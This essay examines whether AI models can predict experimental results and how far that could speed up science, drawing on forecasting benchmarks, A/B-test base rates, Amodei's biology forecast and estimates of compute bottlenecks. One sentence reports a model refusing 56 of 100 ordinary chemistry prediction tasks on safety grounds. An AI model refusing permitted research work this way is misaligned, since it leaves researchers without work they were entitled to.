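Testing how well people or AI models predict results requires experiments whose results are already in, descriptions that stop just before the result, and forecasters who haven't seen it. It also requires knowing how well random guessing would score. Random guessing picks the better of two options half the time. For longer lists, testers often use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the right order, −1 for the exact reverse, and 0 on average for a random order. On a short list, a random order can score well by luck. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, calculated that on their tasks with fewer than seven experiments, a random ranking has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above a threshold of 0.71 to 0.80.

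A useless forecaster can also look accurate when successes are rare. If one idea in ten works, someone who predicts failure every time is right 90% of the time but never identifies an idea that works.

An AI model asked to predict a result may have already read it during training. To prevent this, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used only papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data, and allowed no web search. This works only until developers train models on newer text. Unpublished results are safer, and 16 of Tu and colleagues' 116 tasks use them. The other 100 tasks come from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, which recent models may have read. Tu and colleagues also let the models search the web but forbade them to look up the answers. In 110 of 1,300 runs, a tool returned something that identified the source paper.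 Those runs scored about 0.05 higher than comparable ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Ideas that somebody expected to work

Companies test changes to their websites with controlled experiments called A/B tests, which show the changed page to randomly chosen visitors and the old page to the rest. Teams seldom build a change unless they expect it to help. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often such changes improve the metric they target: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. These figures are rough because the companies count successes in different ways.

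Some ideas that pass an experimental test don't actually work. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas really work, and the test detects 80% of those but also passes 2.5% of the useless ones. On average, 8 working ideas and 2.25 useless ones will pass, so about 22% of the ideas that pass are useless.

Many of the failures do harm. At Microsoft, according to slides by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), about a third of ideas helped, a third made no clear difference and a third made things worse, so releasing every idea untested would have done harm about as often as good.

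These rates show that belief in an idea is weak evidence that it will work, but they are a poor measure of forecasting skill. Success is rarer in a product that engineers have already optimised, as Bing (2013) said of its own search engine. Companies also seldom test the ideas they reject, so nobody knows how much worse those would have done. In one well-known exception, a Microsoft employee suggested a new way to display ad headlines on Bing in 2012. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that managers gave the idea a low priority and left it waiting for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%.

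### Picking the best of many treatments

Field studies that try many treatments at once are a better test, because forecasters have to predict which ones will do best. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katy Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes that encouraged about 61,000 gym members to exercise more. They found that 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27%. The best one offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would be most effective.

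*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared 90 practitioners' forecasts for 53 of the programmes with those of a model that predicted no effect for any of them. The practitioners did no better than the model because they expected effects that were much too large. The model still can't identify which programmes will work, since it makes the same forecast for all of them.

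Noisy measurements may partly explain the judges' failure. The programmes averaged only about 1,100 participants each, and *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, called the evidence on the individual programmes mixed. If half the variation in the measured effects were noise, even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the measured ones at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

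In other studies forecasters have done much better, at least when their forecasts were averaged. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how well 15 treatments would motivate people doing a simple online task. *Predicting Experimental Results* reports that the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes and that 96% of the individuals did worse than this average. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that, among 863 academics, individuals picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, while the average of 30 forecasts was right 86% of the time.

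*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts posted on a public platform, with results for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves the ones that everybody shares. If the answers of n forecasters have a typical correlation of r with one another, the group is worth about

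n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent opinions. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report by the company Squoosh on its own prediction software, had 15 experts predict which version of a web page won an A/B test. Their agreement with one another was 0.53 on a scale where chance is 0, which makes them worth 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.53) ≈ 1.8 independent experts. Their agreement with the real outcomes was about zero. The crowd of academics succeeded and the crowd of web experts failed, so agreement among experts is not by itself a reason to skip a test.

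### AI models and laboratory results

BrainBench, an early test of language models, used pairs of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. A model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. The models chose the real version about 81% of the time, and neuroscientists did so about 63% of the time. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) also reports that both were more likely to be right when they were confident.

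Models trained on text with the word order reversed also do well on BrainBench, according to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), so a high score may require little more than learning statistical patterns. That would not matter if the patterns held for future experiments. A bigger problem is that scientists write abstracts after they know the result, so the background and methods may contain hints that nobody would have before the experiment.

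Sehwag and colleagues avoided this by having specialists write 405 questions about the set-up of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. About 40% are multiple choice with three or four options, and the rest ask for a number or a written prediction. Random guessing would score 10 to 13% overall, because it would almost never get the other formats right. The 15 models they tested scored 14 to 26%, and experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

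The experts were much better than the models at judging which predictions to trust. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, although they did better on questions the experts considered feasible. The experts' judgment is valuable to a laboratory, which can skip an experiment only if it knows which forecasts are reliable. But the experts scored no higher than 20% overall, so they can't have given their highest rating to more than a quarter of the questions.

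Tu and colleagues gave newer models far more help. Each had eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor, scientific software and web access. In one task, the models ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The versions differed only in one additive. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score on the public tasks, 0.478, but refused 56 of the 100 tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra attempted all of them and scored 0.431. The 13 combinations of model and settings scored above the threshold for luck on 34 to 52% of their tasks. A typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order.

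GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one, but scored no better. The models often simulated quantities that were easy to calculate but did not determine the result. They also assumed too often that an outcome rises or falls steadily with temperature, concentration or composition. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another and 0.33 with the measurements, so they shared many of their mistakes, as the web experts did. In 63 reports that stated an expected score, the median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49. Reports with higher expected scores were hardly more likely to score higher.

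On the unpublished tasks, accuracy depended heavily on the quantity being predicted. All 13 set-ups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. When they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages each can withstand, no set-up scored above 0.07 and the worst scored −0.55. A chemist could use a model to avoid most of the conductivity tests, but it would be no help with the voltage tests.

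### Surveys and machine learning

Some social-science results are easier to predict. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies not yet published when its training data ended. Most of these experiments measured how a short text changes people's answers, which is close to what a language model learns from. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found weaker performance on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that a model can produce realistic survey answers and still get the effect of a treatment wrong.

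Machine learning is a convenient field for testing predictions of results because researchers can run new experiments cheaply. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. The resulting system picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On a set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs.

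Wen and colleagues describe models without this training as no better than random guessing, but the scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Independent random guesses would score 25% under this rule, so a model that scored about 50% may have had some ability.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to working programs, and were able to analyse 269 of them. The experiments were new, so their results could not already have been published. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). The worst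 predicted the direction correctly for 69% and accounted for 13% of the variation. All five underestimated the size of large changes, whereas the human forecasters in the social-science studies overestimated effects.

These figures may overstate how well the models would predict the results of ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes be designed to make the program worse, so that the outcomes would vary widely. In ordinary research every idea is an attempt at improvement, so the outcomes are closer together and harder to tell apart.

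### What a forecast is worth with 100 candidates

Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidates, 10 of which work, and wants to find 8 of the 10. If it tests them in random order, the 10 successes divide the 90 failures into 11 groups, with an average of 90/11 ≈ 8.2 failures each. By the eighth success, it has tested eight of these groups and eight successes, or about 73 candidates on average.

Now suppose a forecaster gives each candidate a score, and the laboratory tests the highest scores first. The forecaster's accuracy is the chance that a candidate that works scores higher than one that doesn't. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the average numbers of tests are:

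| Accuracy | Tests to find the first success | Tests to find 8 of 10 | Acceleration factor for 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 9 | 73 | 1 |
| 64% | 4 | 58 | 1.3 |
| 77% | 2 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 9.2 |

The 64% row corresponds roughly to Tu and colleagues' typical run and the 77% row to Wen and colleagues' trained model, though neither study's pairs matched a success with a failure. A forecaster at the 64% level would halve the number of tests for a team that needs a single success, such as one protein that binds to its target. It would save only a fifth of the tests for a team that needs most of the successes, because it would rank some good candidates far down the list.

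The table also shows why high accuracy doesn't make testing unnecessary. Even with a forecaster that is 90% accurate, the laboratory needs 21 tests to find eight successes, and it wouldn't know which eight they were without testing. The acceleration factor can't exceed 9.2 here because the laboratory still has to confirm each success. It could be much larger if successes were rarer.

If a laboratory can run only one test, it should test the candidate with the highest forecast. Bansal and colleagues point out that, in a simple statistical model with many candidates, this choice has, on average, √R² of the best candidate's advantage over an average one. With an R² of 0.49, that is 70%, so forecasts that leave about half of the variation unexplained can still be very useful.

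### Which experiments get into the record

One objection to these tests is that published experiments are easier to predict than open ones. Researchers choose experiments they expect to work, and report the ones that did. In Wen and colleagues' data, both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, which usually presents a new method that beats an older one, so a system could score well by picking the newer idea. They found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 63.6% in a test based on 35 unpublished projects. This drop is consistent with the objection, although the sample is small.

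Tu and colleagues' results don't show such a drop. The nine set-ups with at least 12 scored unpublished tasks averaged 0.32 on both published and unpublished tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the team had made the published tasks harder by leaving out simple trends and using GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs to judge difficulty.

Test builders can also select experiments that are easier to predict. *AssayBench* (2026) contains 1,920 experiments in which researchers disrupted large numbers of genes to see which ones affect some property of a cell. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) builds a smaller test from only those experiments on which the best language model had already shown some success. This is a reasonable way to compare methods. But *Biology-in-the-loop* acknowledges that the sample is not unbiased, so a score on it can't show how predictable such experiments are in general.

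The opposite objection is that people don't run experiments whose results are obvious. Suppose an engineer faces 1,000 questions, answers 900 correctly from theory, and runs experiments on the other 100, after making forecasts that turn out to be right half the time. The engineer's accuracy on the experiments is 50%, although reasoning alone would have answered 95% of all the questions correctly. Forecasters can therefore score poorly on the experiments people choose to run even if reasoning alone would answer most questions correctly.

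The second objection matters less for estimating how many more experiments reasoning could replace, because a better forecaster can only replace experiments that people still run. It does make progress harder to measure, since laboratories will probably stop running the experiments they can predict, and accuracy on the rest could stay flat even as reasoning replaces more experiments. The published record still includes some predictable experiments, as the experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study considered some results feasible to predict without the experiment. Even on those, about one forecast in five was wrong.

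## From fewer experiments to faster progress

A laboratory that needs half as many experiments will not necessarily finish in half the time, because it also spends time thinking and may run many of its experiments at once. Let E be the time a project spends on empirical work and C the time it spends on thinking. If better reasoning divides the empirical time by k, and faster thinking divides the thinking time by s, the project takes

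T = E/k + C/s

Suppose a ten-year project consists of 6 years of empirical work and 4 years of thinking. A reasoner that thinks 100 times as fast as people but needs just as much empirical work finishes in 6.04 years, a speed-up of about 1.7. If it also halves the empirical time, it finishes in 3.04 years, a speed-up of about 3.3. These are the speed-ups for other mixtures, with s = 100 throughout:

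| Empirical work in a ten-year project | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 | 6.4 | 27 |
| 6 years | 1.7 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 9 years | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

When k = 1, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science and calculates that doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 65% faster. In the ten-year project, even instant thinking gives a speed-up of just 1.67. Also cutting the empirical time by a sixth raises it to 2. Kevin Kelly's objection to thinkism is, in effect, that s can be enormous while k stays close to 1.

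The two factors are linked, because a reasoner usually has to think more to get by with less data. Suppose that halving the empirical time takes 100 times as much thinking. At s = 100, the thinking takes 4 years again and the project takes 7 years, longer than it would without the extra analysis. At s = 10,000, the same thinking takes two weeks and the project takes about three years. Very fast thinking can therefore shorten the empirical work too, by making it worthwhile to do analyses that would take people centuries.

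### Experiments in sequence and side by side

The factor k is based on the number of experiments rather than the months they take, so it is not the same as an acceleration factor. The laboratory looking for one infected blood sample among 1,024 can halve the candidates ten times in sequence. Or it can label each sample with ten binary digits, like the variables in the experiments on causes, and test ten mixtures at once, one for each digit, made from the samples that have a 1 in that position. The results then give the infected sample's label. Both methods use ten tests, but the second takes a tenth of the time.

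Bayesian optimisation can slow progress even when it reduces the number of experiments, because it usually runs them one after another. If each experiment takes a week, 30 in sequence take 30 weeks, while a company with 300 sets of equipment could run 300 in one week. The optimiser needs a tenth as many experiments, an acceleration factor of 10, but takes 30 times as long.

The speed of progress depends on how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence and how long each round takes. Suppose the six years of empirical work consist of 12 rounds, each with two months of preparation and measurement and four months of waiting for cells or animals to respond. Robots that made preparation and measurement almost instantaneous would reduce the total to four years, so k would be 1.5. A reasoner that learned enough from each round to need only six rounds would make k = 2, and combining the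 two would make k = 3. Robots can also run more experiments in each round, but this saves time only if the extra results make a later round unnecessary.

To go much further, researchers have to shorten the wait, for example by finding a measurement at one week that reliably predicts the result at four months. They can confirm its reliability only by comparing it with enough four-month results, though they may already have these on file.

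Better equipment can speed up DNA sequencing a great deal because sequencing doesn't require waiting for a patient to get better or worse. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the Human Genome Project as an example of people noticing a bottleneck and removing it. The project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of only 1.15, and mapped most of the genome in the last two. But the equipment kept improving, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 about twenty years later.

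### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known forecast for biology comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct laboratory robots and human staff. He lists five things that limit the value of extra intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is about a tenfold speed-up. For the example project to speed up that much, k would have to be about 6, or about 9 if nine of the ten years were empirical work.

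Amodei does not estimate k directly. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons: the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck; many could have been made years earlier; and most do not depend on one another. If these discoveries accounted for half of the progress and came ten times as often, but nothing else sped up, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. The forecast therefore also relies on his claim that most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.

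His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists found in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. Part of that delay came from a failure to make connections, but much of it came from the laboratory work required. Japanese researchers reported the strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2005 other biologists noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could do only because people had sequenced those viruses by then. Experiments in 2007 showed that the system protects bacteria against infection, and further experiments up to 2012 showed how its cutting enzyme finds its target. A better reasoner could have proposed earlier that CRISPR was a defence system and chosen the experiments faster, but would have had trouble skipping them.

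Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean a speed-up of about 100 times or more. The difference is that ten years allow many successive rounds of experiments, while one year allows very few. Having many researchers can increase how much gets done in each round, but it does not shorten the rounds.

Clinical trials are the hardest part of the forecast to believe, since a drug now takes about ten years to get through them. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports this. To have a good chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs about

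16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the typical spread between patients. For d = 0.1 that is 1,600 patients per group, and for d = 1 it is 16. A drug that works ten times as well therefore needs a hundredth as many patients to prove it. But a large benefit doesn't reveal rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. And if the aim is to prevent a disease that takes ten years to develop, they have to wait for it to develop, or trust a substitute measure.

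Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months. Those trials were quick partly because the disease was spreading fast. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and needed only 170 infections for their final analysis, which came within months. A trial of an equally effective vaccine against a rare disease would have needed far more people or time. Amodei thinks a drug could eventually take about a year from start to finish, and that better animal and cell models will reduce the number of attempts. He accepts that ageing is a special problem because it happens over decades, and notes that people might double the human lifespan without being able to confirm it within the ten years.

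Researchers can also save time by testing more drugs at once, even if their predictions don't improve. With a success rate of about 8%, 30 independent candidates have a 92% chance of producing at least one approved drug. This takes a lot of money and many patients, and the candidates will not be independent if they are all based on the same mistaken theory of the disease.

### Data that comes only from use

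In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that much progress can happen before AI systems are deployed in the world. He argues that nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for it. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to run a company or negotiate, but few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Software is an exception because the text is the work itself. Even a system that learned a thousand times more from each example would gain nothing where there are no examples, and Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

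Reed thinks simulation does not solve this, because an isolated system cannot check whether its simulation is right. Some of the missing information also depends on choices that customers, voters or opponents have not made yet. A system that improved itself using only its own tests would get better at the tests and not much else. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law for this reason, since the law says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

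This argument works best for tasks whose outcome depends on how other people respond. In the natural sciences, the relevant data exist for some quantities but not for others. With the unpublished battery electrolytes, for example, AI models could predict conductivity but not the range of voltages. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

He also says that practice has to happen in serial time, which is only partly true. A million copies of a system in use for one day gather about 2,700 years of combined experience, but they can't find out in that day whether a five-year business plan works. The objection applies only partly to Amodei's forecast, because the AI systems he describes run experiments from the start. Reed is mainly arguing against the idea that a data centre largely cut off from the economy could produce the same results.

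Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on what happens after an invention works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

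In the formula, this adds a period D that neither k nor s shortens. If the example project takes ten years and its product takes another ten to spread, then s = 100 and k = 2 reduce the total from 20 years to 13, a speed-up of 1.5 instead of 3.3. Amodei replies that medicine is unusual because doctors generally adopt new drugs once regulators approve them.

### How theory could replace trials

The forum post *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that practice is useful only for what it reveals about how a situation works, and that anyone who already knows how it works can figure out what to do without practice. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good opening move without playing a game.

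A commenter objected that the post assumes what people need experience to learn. The post's author conceded that practice is often the most efficient way to learn how a situation works, but said it need not involve the finished product. Engineers could learn enough from small experiments, some not involving rockets, to build a rocket that works the first time, although this would rarely be economical. One of the post's fiercest critics similarly suggested that a pinball player could learn a table's irregularities by filming a ball rolled across it in various directions, without playing thousands of games.

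So both accept that a clever reasoner needs fewer experiments than people do, and both have it gather some data. The remaining dispute is over the size of k. One participant compared compressing 500 years of research into five weeks with compressing it into 50 years, and thought the choice made no difference to the final state. The speed-ups are 5,200 and 10, respectively. That difference may not matter to someone interested only in where technology ends up, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for it.

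In *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, the AI-risk FAQ site AISafety.info says that an AI could also save time by using approximate simulations, running many experiments in parallel, and working at the scale of molecules, where processes finish very quickly. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI could replace one slow, reliable test with many fast, unreliable ones. Five tests that are each right 80% of the time give the right answer by majority vote about 94% of the time, if they don't share a flaw, such as using mouse cells that differ from human ones.

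The same page also suggests building a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this in 1977, when some people still doubted that general relativity would affect satellite clocks as predicted. They gave a GPS test satellite a correction that they could switch on from the ground, left it off for about 20 days, and measured almost exactly the drift that Einstein's theory predicts. The page describes the arrangement as two clocks. The method becomes difficult when there are many unknowns, since ten independent yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Ten switches can cover them all, but finding the right settings takes measurements.

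### Choosing a design that can be predicted

The best reply to the argument from incompressibility is that a designer needs only one design that works, and can look for it among the predictable ones. AISafety.info suggests that a superintelligence could search all possible routes to a technology and pick the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if people would never have chosen it. Suppose there are a million possible designs for a device and only one in 1,000 is predictable. If 1% of the predictable designs meet the requirements, a good enough reasoner could build any of those ten without experimenting first.

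Engineers design digital circuits to use two voltages far enough apart that small disturbances don't matter, so a chip designer can test most of a circuit's logic in software. Even so, in a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of custom chip projects had a first version that worked without changes. Competition pushes designers to make chips as complicated as they think they can get right, and they often misjudge that limit.

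A designer can also use a safety margin in place of a test. Suppose the metallurgist's prediction of how long a cracked turbine blade will last could be too high by a factor of three. Under the crack-growth law with an exponent of 3, reducing the stress range by about 31% makes the blade last three times as long, which covers the error. The engine would be heavier or less powerful as a result, which might be acceptable for a backup generator but not for an airliner.

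This approach works only if the customer needs less than the best possible design could deliver. The designer must also know which designs are predictable, which usually takes experience. Someone unaware of the effect of surface roughness would wrongly think a dimpled golf ball was one of the predictable designs. In a new field, nobody may know of any predictable designs yet. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that this is true of self-replicating machines not based on living cells, because people know too little about how their parts would behave together. A designer could instead start from proteins, whose behaviour is much better known, but only because biologists have done so many experiments on them.

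In medicine, the goal requires working with a hard system. A drug designer can choose among countless molecules, but the drug has to work in the patient's body. Similarly, a government trying to end a particular recession has to deal with the economy as it is, and an army has to deal with an opponent who is looking for weaknesses in its plan.

Doctors can still choose treatments whose effects are easier to predict. Someone with type 1 diabetes lacks insulin, and replacing it works even though nobody can simulate the patient's whole metabolism. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease, using a gene editor that they and their colleagues had designed in six months to correct one of his mutations. They knew which letter of his DNA was wrong and what the healthy version does, so they could predict the treatment's main effect. But they tested it in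 cells and animals first and started him on a low dose. This approach is much less useful for diseases such as Alzheimer's or depression, where nobody knows what to correct.

### Experiments in AI research

AI research should be close to the best case for fast progress, because its experiments run on computers and can start as soon as someone has written the code. But they still take computing power and time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the final training of a leading model can take three months or more.

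Economists describe how well one input can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of thinking. If the two are equally important at the start, a standard formula for the research effort they produce together is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

and for σ = 1 it becomes √(K × L). Starting from K = L = 1 and increasing only the thinking gives these values of F:

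| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments eventually stops further thinking from helping. If it is above 1, thinking can replace experiments almost indefinitely. (Research effort is not the same as progress, because discoveries may get harder to make.)

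In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it for each employee. Such a strong response to prices suggests that computing and labour can easily replace each other, and the paper's estimate of σ was 2.58.

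They then accounted for larger models needing larger experiments by measuring the input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace these experiments at all.

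The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, because they had a figure for only one company in one year. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

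Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from the research group Epoch AI that applies an estimate from American manufacturing to AI research. Economists have estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in manufacturing. If it held for AI research, that value would be low enough to stop the research from accelerating for long without more computing power. But factory workers and machines are a poor guide to researchers and experiments.

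A more informative question may be how well small experiments predict large ones. If a method that works in a model a thousandth of the size also works in the full model, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would need for one at full size. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, because a model's errors often fall along a smooth curve as it grows, which is a useful kind of compressible structure. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a handful of methods that help more in larger models may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Small experiments would underestimate how much these methods help.

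*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies should publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Its rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. For AI progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each point gained on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents became available, and they think the figure is rising.

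Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In their model, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, so it shows what would happen if experiments were not a bottleneck. They add that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up other technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

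### Mathematics

Mathematics has almost no empirical work in the sense used here. If E = 0, the formula becomes T = C/s, so the speed-up equals s. Mathematicians do try examples to see what might be true, but these trials are calculations, so they speed up along with the rest of the work.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result is interesting.

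Checking is therefore becoming the slow part of the work. If each manuscript took two weeks, one expert would need about 28 years to check all 722. But a few hundred experts could finish in a couple of months, and a computer can do most of the checking when there is a formal proof.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest on tasks like these, whose results are easy to check, including many parts of mathematics, programming and the improvement of algorithms. They warn that this fast progress may not carry over to tasks that matter more to the wider economy. If the 722 manuscripts had been proposals for new drugs, testing each one on 200 patients in a phase 2 trial would require 144,400 volunteers. If each patient were followed for a year, every trial would last at least that long, however quickly an AI had written the proposals.
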